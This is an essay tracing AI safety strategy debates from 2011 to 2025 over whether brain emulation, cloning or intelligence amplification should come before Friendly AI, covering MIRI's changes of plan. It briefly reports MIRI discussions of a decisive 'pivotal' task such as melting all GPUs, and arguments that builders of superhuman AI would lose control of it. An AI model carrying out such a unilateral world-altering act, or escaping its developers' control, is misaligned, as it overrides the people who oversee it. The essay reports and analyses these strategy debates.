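The clones might also have aims of their own. Yudkowsky had proposed that a Friendly AI (FAI) should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A commenter asked what would happen if the clones decided to extrapolate only their own wishes. One reader wasn't sure this would be worse than using everybody's, and another would happily have trusted the physicist Richard Feynman with the job. Both readers took the question lightly, even though it concerned who would decide humanity's future.

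Wei Dai wanted clones of one person partly because people with the same genes and upbringing would have similar values and so cooperate better. But if one of them had a selfish aim or a mistaken belief about AI, the other 9,999 would probably share it, and nobody inside the project would object. Eth prefers emulations of people from diverse cultures, and suggests that such a group, if well coordinated, would come closer to what humanity as a whole wants. Eth also expects the first uploads to be more ethical than average, because the public would argue about whom to choose. If the market chose instead, firms would copy whichever workers were most profitable. Eth, following the economist Robin Hanson, suggests that these workers might be unusually careful and law-abiding, but their world would also be more competitive than ours, and firms might drop safeguards they felt they couldn't afford.

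### Emulation research might produce the wrong kind of AI

The Singularity Institute asked attendees about emulation at a two-day workshop after its Singularity Summit in 2011. In a short report, the institute described the exercise as an expert elicitation with many design shortcomings. By one later account, every attendee wished that emulation would arrive before other human-level AI. The group estimated a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch, whether Friendly or not, came first. Its best guess was still that humanity should not accelerate the technologies that lead to emulation.

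The group thought that a push for emulation would, if anything, make machine superintelligence arrive sooner, and that sooner was worse, all else equal. It used this as a tiebreaker, which suggests that the other considerations were roughly even.

The group thought neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before a full brain emulation. A reader of the report doubted this, arguing that going from simulated neurons to a brain-like AI would be about as hard as going from transistors to an ordinary AI. Another reader answered that neurons, unlike transistors, have already been shaped by evolution to produce intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them. Researchers could also simulate the brain's simpler parts long before the whole.

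Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a good outcome is 50% if emulation comes first and 5% if neuromorphic AI does. In some futures where de novo AI would have come first, a push for emulation causes one of these two to come first instead. Given the workshop's 14% chance of a good outcome if de novo AI comes first, the push improves the odds only if emulation comes first in more than a fifth of those changed futures. If the push also makes superintelligence arrive sooner in all the other futures, emulation has to come first more often than that.

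When the report came out, Wei Dai asked whether the timing argument also counted against accelerating de novo AI. He was told that it did, and that the institute recommended against accelerating it. The institute considered its own research an exception because it worked on selected topics that favoured Friendliness, and it accepted that emulation might have such topics too. Wei Dai found it very hard to favour Friendliness by choosing topics this way. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI. He said he knew much less about emulation, but guessed that it offered more topics that wouldn't contribute much to neuromorphic AI. He also said he was much more pessimistic than the workshop's 14% figure implied.

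Another participant in that discussion asked what emulation would change, since emulated researchers would accelerate UFAI along with FAI. Wei Dai answered that an FAI project needs a large advantage to beat UFAI, but could win a race for emulation by a small margin. The winners would then have no strong reason to rush to AI and could take time to think. The other participant replied, "No strong reason but natural stupidity", and concluded that people should work out enough theory beforehand to make such a delay respectable.

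Salamon and Shulman make the fullest case for that delay. They think simulated researchers would eventually design an AI, so a world of emulations wouldn't be stable, but it would probably be a better place to design one. If a country had a four-year lead in emulation, as the United States had with the atomic bomb, and enough hardware to run its researchers at a thousand times human speed, it could spend four thousand subjective years on safety before its rivals caught up. Emulations would also speed up along with their computers, so from their point of view computers would stop getting faster, and they could keep better track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

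The figure of four thousand years depends on the hardware. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that data centres use for AI, and would run at no more than about five times human speed. At that speed, a four-year lead would give an emulated researcher about twenty years to work. At the stated cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, running one researcher nonstop for a year would cost $175 million to $700 million. These estimates may well fall as chips improve, but a country with a short lead would have to rely on early emulations.

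Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation requires hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in all three also helps people build brain-like AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops this into an argument against the whole field. A finished emulation would be very valuable, since it could make itself smarter and then help prevent a catastrophe. But researchers will get there gradually, through partial emulations that reproduce only some of what makes brains powerful. AI companies could use each partial result at once, so the research does harm until it completely succeeds, and most projects will stop before then.

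The essay argues that using machine learning to avoid the hardest neuroscience could produce an emulation that doesn't work like a human brain, because it is easier for training to find something that works than to find what the brain actually does. The emulation might behave like a particular person for thirty seconds and then become alien as its artificial learning rules took over. That would undermine the main reason for preferring emulation, which is that a copied person comes with human values. A secret project could in theory keep its partial results from AI companies, but the author doubts it could stay secret until it had a working emulation. The author is slightly more sympathetic to mapping the brain's wiring, as long as nobody tries to work out its learning algorithms along the way.

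Neuromorphic AI is a major concern because it may be worse than either de novo AI or emulation. Eth reports Nick Bostrom's view that it would be messier than de novo AI, and so harder to align, and would lack the compassion of a copied person. Bostrom also seems to prefer that de novo AI come before emulation, because humanity has to survive the arrival of de novo AI sooner or later, and emulation would add a transition with its own risks. Eth replies that the extra transition is fairly safe and makes the dangerous transition to de novo AI safer. Eth supports speeding up emulation only where the work gives emulation a significant advantage over neuromorphic AI, and proposes tiny probes that could record from inside living brain tissue.

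Forecasts that AI will arrive sooner have revived interest in emulation without settling this dispute. The organisers of the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* recalled earlier concerns that neuroscience research for emulation might boost AI without helping safety, and said that no consensus had developed. A year later, the page for the *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* said that some people were considering whether emulation or brain-computer interfaces could be sped up enough to arrive before AI. On the estimates in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, emulation could not. The paper puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest unless AI speeds up the work, and even that date is generally for simulating a brain for a few seconds.

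### More geniuses would speed up everything

Cloning and embryo selection avoid the neuromorphic problem, but the people they produce could still work on any kind of AI. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, listed five considerations about intelligence amplification (IA). He said he had sketched them quickly and that colleagues, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with some of his views.

| Consideration | Muehlhauser's verdict |
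|---|---|
| FAI may need a large team with IQs above 200, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build UFAI by trial and error. | Doubtful. People in the lower range could probably work out FAI in 50 to 150 years if they tried the right problems and UFAI were not racing them. |
| FAI researchers could gain ground by keeping an IA technique to themselves. | "Awfully hard", unless the technique had a drawback such as a 10% chance of cancer, which only the most devoted would accept. |
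| Powerful IA would spread widely and speed up the economy and science in general. | The dominant consideration, and probably bad for FAI. |
| IA may make people more rational and better at philosophy, so that more of them notice the danger and act sensibly. | Probably not a large benefit. |
| IA may make designers' understanding count for more in AI development, compared with hardware and accumulated knowledge. | Probably true, but too small an effect to change the outcome. |

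Muehlhauser leaned "sadly" towards the view that a world with slower economic growth has a better chance of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had argued for this earlier in 2013, because he thought cheap hardware and many people working in parallel help unfriendly AI more than Friendly AI. Muehlhauser also wasn't confident that rationality keeps improving with IQ beyond about 140. He knew too many very intelligent people who would be happy with an AI that filled the universe with complexity for its own sake, and he cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on how people can have high IQs without being rational.

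One commenter thought Muehlhauser had asked the wrong question about the first consideration. Ordinary researchers might well be able to build an FAI, but a team may get only one attempt, so the important question is how often a team that believes it has succeeded is right. Smarter people should miss fewer vital details and be more likely to notice in time that something has gone wrong. Another commenter granted that a pill adding 50 IQ points would not make the world more rational, but expected people who took it to benefit more from rationality training. Both replies seem right to me, but they concern people trying to build FAI, and Muehlhauser was mainly worried about everyone else.

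Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised that worry in a 2025 comment on Wei Dai's post about the old debate. He described the comment as about 75% honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy. He observed that existing geniuses mostly don't work on Friendly AI and have done more to advance unfriendly AI, so the simplest prediction is that more geniuses would speed up both and the world would end up in the same place sooner.

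Byrnes then considered ways to rescue the idea. He thought one of them, Wei Dai's inverted U, didn't fit the people he could observe, among whom raw intelligence and good judgement about AI risk seemed "somewhat orthogonal". He also didn't expect a few thousand geniuses to improve decisions at the top, since millions of people are already smarter than many of those in charge. He had more sympathy for selecting embryos for personality as well as intelligence, but the science for that doesn't exist yet. In December 2025 he added that even if it did, he saw no reason to expect parents to favour truth-seeking children who would help with AI risk over future heads of AI companies.

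Supporters of amplification can answer that today's geniuses may all be on the rising side of the curve, in which case their record is what Wei Dai would predict. But accepting this answer means giving up on the methods he called known, because clones of von Neumann would fall within the range of people Byrnes has already observed, or only slightly outside it. Getting well past that range would take drastic genome engineering or enhanced emulations, which pose the greatest danger to sanity and values.

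A better reply starts from Byrnes's own prediction. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that today's researchers need 60 years to build UFAI and 200 to build FAI. Doubling everyone's speed cuts these to 30 and 100. UFAI still comes first, but a ban on it would have to last 70 years instead of 140. Amplification would therefore help if the world could enforce a ban. Otherwise it would do harm, because lawmakers and diplomats would have 30 years to prepare instead of 60.

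The remaining replies suggest ways to make amplification benefit safety in particular. A commenter on the 2011 post wanted an organisation to start planning how to use uploading and amplification for FAI, for instance by writing better textbooks on FAI theory for the smarter people who come later. In the comments on Muehlhauser's list, someone suggested that people who care about FAI should be early users of genetic enhancement and raise their children to care about it too, perhaps with MIRI paying for the procedure as an employee benefit. By 2025, Wei Dai had shifted his emphasis towards competence in philosophy and strategy, which he thought humans were terrible at compared with inventing technology. He considered better strategic thinking in humans a fairly safe aim, but he knew of no obvious way to produce it, and the companies that sell embryo selection rank embryos on predicted IQ.

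## How did AI safety strategists treat the idea afterwards?

In 2011, support for IA at first seemed to be growing, because Justin Shovelain's draft had persuaded most of its readers. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* asked whether the draft was secret. Wei Dai replied that he had noticed nothing particularly sensitive in it and presumed Shovelain would release it when it was ready. In 2025 he could not recall any online discussion of it after that.

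Muehlhauser took up Wei Dai's question in *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series that began in March 2012 and reached intelligence amplification (IA) in its sixth part, on 27 September 2013. He thought the world would probably settle into one of four lasting conditions within a couple of centuries: Friendly AI, unfriendly AI, extinction from another cause, or a global government able to prevent AI. He listed several ways to make Friendly AI more likely, including speeding up IA, technical research, strategy research, brain emulation and better institutions. He had Shovelain's old notes and comments from Wei Dai, but he leaned against IA because it would probably speed up everything else.

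### What Wei Dai worked on

Wei Dai did change his own plans. When Yudkowsky asked whether he had a concrete alternative to building FAI, he listed five things he favoured:

- research on strategy
- a push for human intelligence enhancement
- a push for some government to take an insurmountable technological lead through large-scale enhancement
- work on those FAI problems that would not bring AI closer, such as ethics and the nature of consciousness
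- publicity about the dangers of AI

Yudkowsky doubted that work on Friendly AI would make things worse, since good deeds often achieve nothing but rarely backfire completely. Wei Dai answered that AI researchers are equally unconvinced that their own work does harm. He compared Yudkowsky to philosophers who think they have solved a problem, and said nearly all such solutions turn out to be wrong or at least incomplete.

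By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory. He reasoned that even a complete solution would leave so many other FAI problems open that success without emulation or IA would remain very unlikely. He therefore thought the work would do harm if it made UFAI even slightly more likely to come first. He wanted to suspend it until emulation or IA arrived, or until it became clear that AI was much easier than either.

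Another researcher replied that a few people abstaining would hardly slow unfriendly AI, but would give up the small chance of getting friendly AI right. Wei Dai thought their abstaining would matter more, because they were a large share of the people trying to get decision theory right for AI. He expected AIXI, an idealised mathematical design for a general-purpose agent, to fail because its decision theory was wrong. If so, anyone who published a correct theory would remove an obstacle for the builders of unfriendly AI.

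### Bostrom's verdict

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a far larger audience to the comparison of routes to superintelligence. According to *SRG 4*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, Bostrom thought biological enhancement and brain emulation would both probably succeed after enough incremental progress, while the path to AI was less clear and might involve a sudden jump. He also thought the choice of route might matter a lot even if they all led to similar capabilities.

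Later in the book Bostrom distinguished "state risks", which grow with the time spent in a dangerous condition, from "step risks", which come with a particular transition. Faster progress shortens exposure to asteroids and other state risks. The arrival of superintelligence is a step risk, so the danger depends on how well people have prepared by then. Enhancement would speed up both AI and the preparations. Bostrom expected the preparations to gain more, because people have to work out how to control a superintelligence in advance rather than by trial and error, so on balance he favoured enhancement.

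Muehlhauser had considered nearly the same effect a year earlier and judged it too small to change the outcome. Neither of them measured it, so a reader could reasonably agree with either.

Bostrom was more doubtful about emulation because it would add an extra transition, and he couldn't tell whether the total risk would fall. He concluded that emulation first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI. Wei Dai was one of them, so he could accept Bostrom's whole analysis and still want emulation first.

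### Why so few people took it up

Under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a participant asked Wei Dai why the case for enhancement had never gathered support. Dai said he hadn't pursued it much because it didn't seem to be his comparative advantage and Shovelain's effort appeared to be going well. He said he would be surprised if Yudkowsky's insistence on building Friendly AI directly had nothing to do with what followed, though he had no direct evidence. He added that Yudkowsky's rejection in the 2008 chapter of amplifying intelligence first probably influenced the many people who deferred to Yudkowsky.

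The participant who had asked found that rejection "fairly tepid" and had always understood Yudkowsky to mean that enhancement was good but that he happened to be working on FAI. They remembered several recent conversations in which people assumed MIRI was already working on enhancement. From 2011 to 2021, the participant too would have said that FAI was a better use of their own talents. They now think this was a mistake, because almost nobody was working seriously on enhancement.

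These accounts are compatible. A mild preference from the person everyone deferred to could have sent nearly all the available people into FAI, and because the preference was mild, they could have assumed that someone else was working on enhancement. A third explanation in the thread was that eugenics makes "your grandma gasp and frown" and brings no quick benefit to the people who work on it. Those drawbacks probably put off donors and officials, but they are a less convincing explanation for a community that was comfortable discussing uploads and superintelligence.

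The one detailed assessment from MIRI, Muehlhauser's 2013 post, had little lasting influence. Wei Dai came across it by chance during the 2025 discussion and said it appeared to be a reply to Shovelain and himself. He didn't mention that he had given feedback on it.

### MIRI's changes of plan

By 2013 MIRI had moved away from strategy research. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from that year, Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling Friendliness by itself, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He didn't insist that MIRI build the AI in-house, but he had little hope that MIRI could make a careless project's AI safe by bringing it results at the last moment. Muehlhauser said he had switched from strategy to technical work partly because technical work attracted very able people more easily, and because other groups had taken over some of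 MIRI's earlier activities. That switch may explain why nobody at MIRI followed up Muehlhauser's notes on amplification.

The next plan was for a more limited AI. One participant in the 2025 debate dated the change to about 2016. In its fundraising appeal for the following year, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future:

1. Humanity needs a stable period in which to work out what it wants.
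2. Before that, someone has to end the "acute risk period", in which AI could cause a catastrophe within decades.
3. Ending it takes some powerful technology, and MIRI expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive before any other technology that could do the job.
4. Developers should therefore build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities it needs for a small set of science and engineering tasks.

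A former insider recalled discussions at MIRI about what the decisive task might be, such as melting all the GPUs, the chips that run AI. When someone suggested making billions of dollars, others replied that the task had to be much bigger. The participant who dated the change said that once the world was stable, a team "of probably-uploads" could solve Friendliness in full. The plan therefore included enhanced humans, but only after the first powerful AI.

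Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser, wrote in December 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as a joke (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

MIRI changed strategy in 2023, when it began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. When it explained the change in January 2024, it ranked policy and communications above research. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI said it hoped governments would stop frontier development for long enough to find "some realistic path forward".

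A footnote to the January update takes a position very close to Wei Dai's in 2011. Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity, at its current level of ability, should not try to align AI. It should first enhance people, for example by uploading, and let the smarter people work out alignment. Soares also argued on practical grounds that regulators would struggle to tell when AI development had become safe enough to resume, whereas enhancement carries far lower risks and its success is easier to recognise.

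Not everyone at MIRI shared this pessimism about unenhanced researchers. A commenter on the update objected that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest, and humans didn't have to become a more intelligent species to make that advance. The objection is a good one, because MIRI's failure is evidence that the problem is hard but doesn't show that human intelligence is the obstacle.

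### The position in the 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). They make their case for enhancing human intelligence in the book's online supplement, in *Why would making humans smarter help?* They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that present-day humans' belief that they have a solution is poor evidence that they do.

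Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with alchemists, who wrongly believed they knew how to make gold. Scientists usually survive such mistakes and learn from them, but a mistake about superintelligence could kill everyone. They hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect to succeed only when they were actually going to.

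Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter researchers than Wei Dai did in 2011. He was content with von Neumann's level, but they think clones of von Neumann would not be enough. They also expect less trouble with values than critics of amplification do, because modestly enhanced people would keep ordinary human brains and emotions. Yudkowsky and Soares would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. They accept that fears of a power grab are reasonable.

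Yudkowsky and Soares are firm that enhancement cannot run alongside AI development. The enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so governments would first have to shut down the AI companies. Wei Dai had mentioned delaying AI only in passing, but this plan starts with it. They are much less sure that the biology would work, and they present enhancement as the most promising of several things to try after a shutdown.

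### Wei Dai's response to MIRI's change of mind

Wei Dai had reason to feel vindicated, but in a comment on MIRI's 2024 update he warned that MIRI was probably overconfident about how difficult alignment is. He doubted that anyone could be so certain this far ahead, and MIRI's arguments hadn't convinced him otherwise. He recalled that his main disagreement with MIRI in 2011 had also been about overconfidence, at that time in its ability to quickly solve both AI and alignment.

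He put the chance of doom from alignment failing at about 50%, and the chance of doom if alignment succeeds also at about 50%. He counted losing most of the future's potential value as doom, even if humanity survived. These figures imply a total risk of about 75%, since half of the remaining half is another quarter. He considered this more than enough to justify something like a pause.

The second figure matters for amplification too. If solving alignment still leaves an even chance of losing most of the future's value, smarter researchers would also have to prevent whatever else could cause that loss.

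His practical worry was that errors in a large publicity campaign could discredit everyone who wants a pause. Another comment described how this might happen. If alignment researchers appeared to make progress and the public couldn't tell whether it was real, people who had called alignment nearly hopeless would lose credibility. Someone from MIRI's side replied that its public case doesn't rest on that claim alone, and that people should trust MIRI less if it turned out to be wrong.

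### The argument reopened in 2025

In a 2025 post, Wei Dai argued that MIRI's old plan to build Friendly AI was bad even on the evidence available at the time. MIRI abandoned the plan mainly because alignment proved hard, but Dai gave five objections that would apply even if alignment had been easy. Byrnes and others replied to these objections.

| Wei Dai's objection | Answer from the other side |
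|---|---|
| MIRI would have relied on its own controversial theory of what moral claims mean. | Any other project would do the same, or worse. |
| A small team could not find every hidden safety problem, so launching the AI would have been reckless, and never launching it would have made the plan pointless. | A team can hold back unless it has a solution that survives very thorough checking. |
| A small group would have gained the power to alter or destroy the world. | Key people in almost any project will end up in that position. |
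| Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this, had they known. | If a team waits for global consensus, someone else will build the AI. |
| The plan inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race and drowned out calls for a pause. | Publicity about powerful AI may have done that, but trying to build FAI probably did not. |

On the last point, Wei Dai noted that Shane Legg had learned of AGI from a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes replied that MIRI could have tried to build FAI without giving talks or making introductions. He guessed that Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, had expected MIRI to fail and felt no need to beat it. Byrnes seems right that the project didn't logically require the talks, but the same people were behind both, and neither he nor Wei Dai cited a founder's own account of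 their motives.

In the argument over checking, Wei Dai pointed to cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs and found years later that an assumption was false. He argued that a small team working quickly and in secret would be much less likely to catch its errors. His opponent answered that experts can build systems that are probably quite secure, and that other people's overconfidence doesn't show that an expert is wrong. They eventually agreed that nobody knows how to meet the standard an AGI would require, but still disagreed over how high that standard should be in desperate circumstances.

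Byrnes's broader complaint was that Wei Dai had listed the faults of a plan that its defenders already considered terrible, only less terrible than the others. He asked what Wei Dai would propose instead. Wei Dai responded with his 2011 proposal, and Byrnes then raised his objection about the effects of having more geniuses.

The participant who had at first doubted that MIRI itself ever planned to build FAI was more receptive. They thought strategies like human intelligence augmentation "now look like much better bets" and that Wei Dai deserved some credit for seeing this early. They didn't think Yudkowsky deserved much blame, because he had argued so tentatively.

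Wei Dai ended the post by saying that AI needs to be paused or slowed down, and said he would have drawn the same conclusion twelve years earlier. The post mentions enhancement only in a footnote that quotes his 2004 advice. He wants time "to figure all this out", regardless of who does it.

### Getting AI to do the work

The leading AI companies have taken a different route to more capable alignment researchers. In 2023 OpenAI set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run many copies of it. It disbanded the team responsible within a year, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, moved to Anthropic to continue this kind of work.

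Automated researchers are appealing because they avoid the long wait that embryo selection requires. A company can copy one as soon as it has it, and nobody has to stop the AI race while children grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve problems the best humans can't would already be dangerous. They add that nobody has correct answers to train it on, or a way to check whether its proposals are safe.

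In a LessWrong discussion comparing human enhancement with automated research, one commenter said that enhancement is the biological problem of making people smarter when their values are presumed good, while automated research has to give good values to AIs that are presumed intelligent. Another commenter thought that enhancement's supporters conceded too much by assuming that human values would survive a large increase in intelligence. If they would, the commenter reasoned, then perhaps values are robust enough that people could align AI without enhancing anyone.

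Some strategists who want international control of AI would also use the time it provides for AI research. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a deal under which American and Chinese auditors inspect data centres in each other's countries, with at least 98.5% of China's chips at sites open to American inspection. Once each country can see what the other is doing, they coordinate their AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares would have both countries stop that research and invest in making people smarter.
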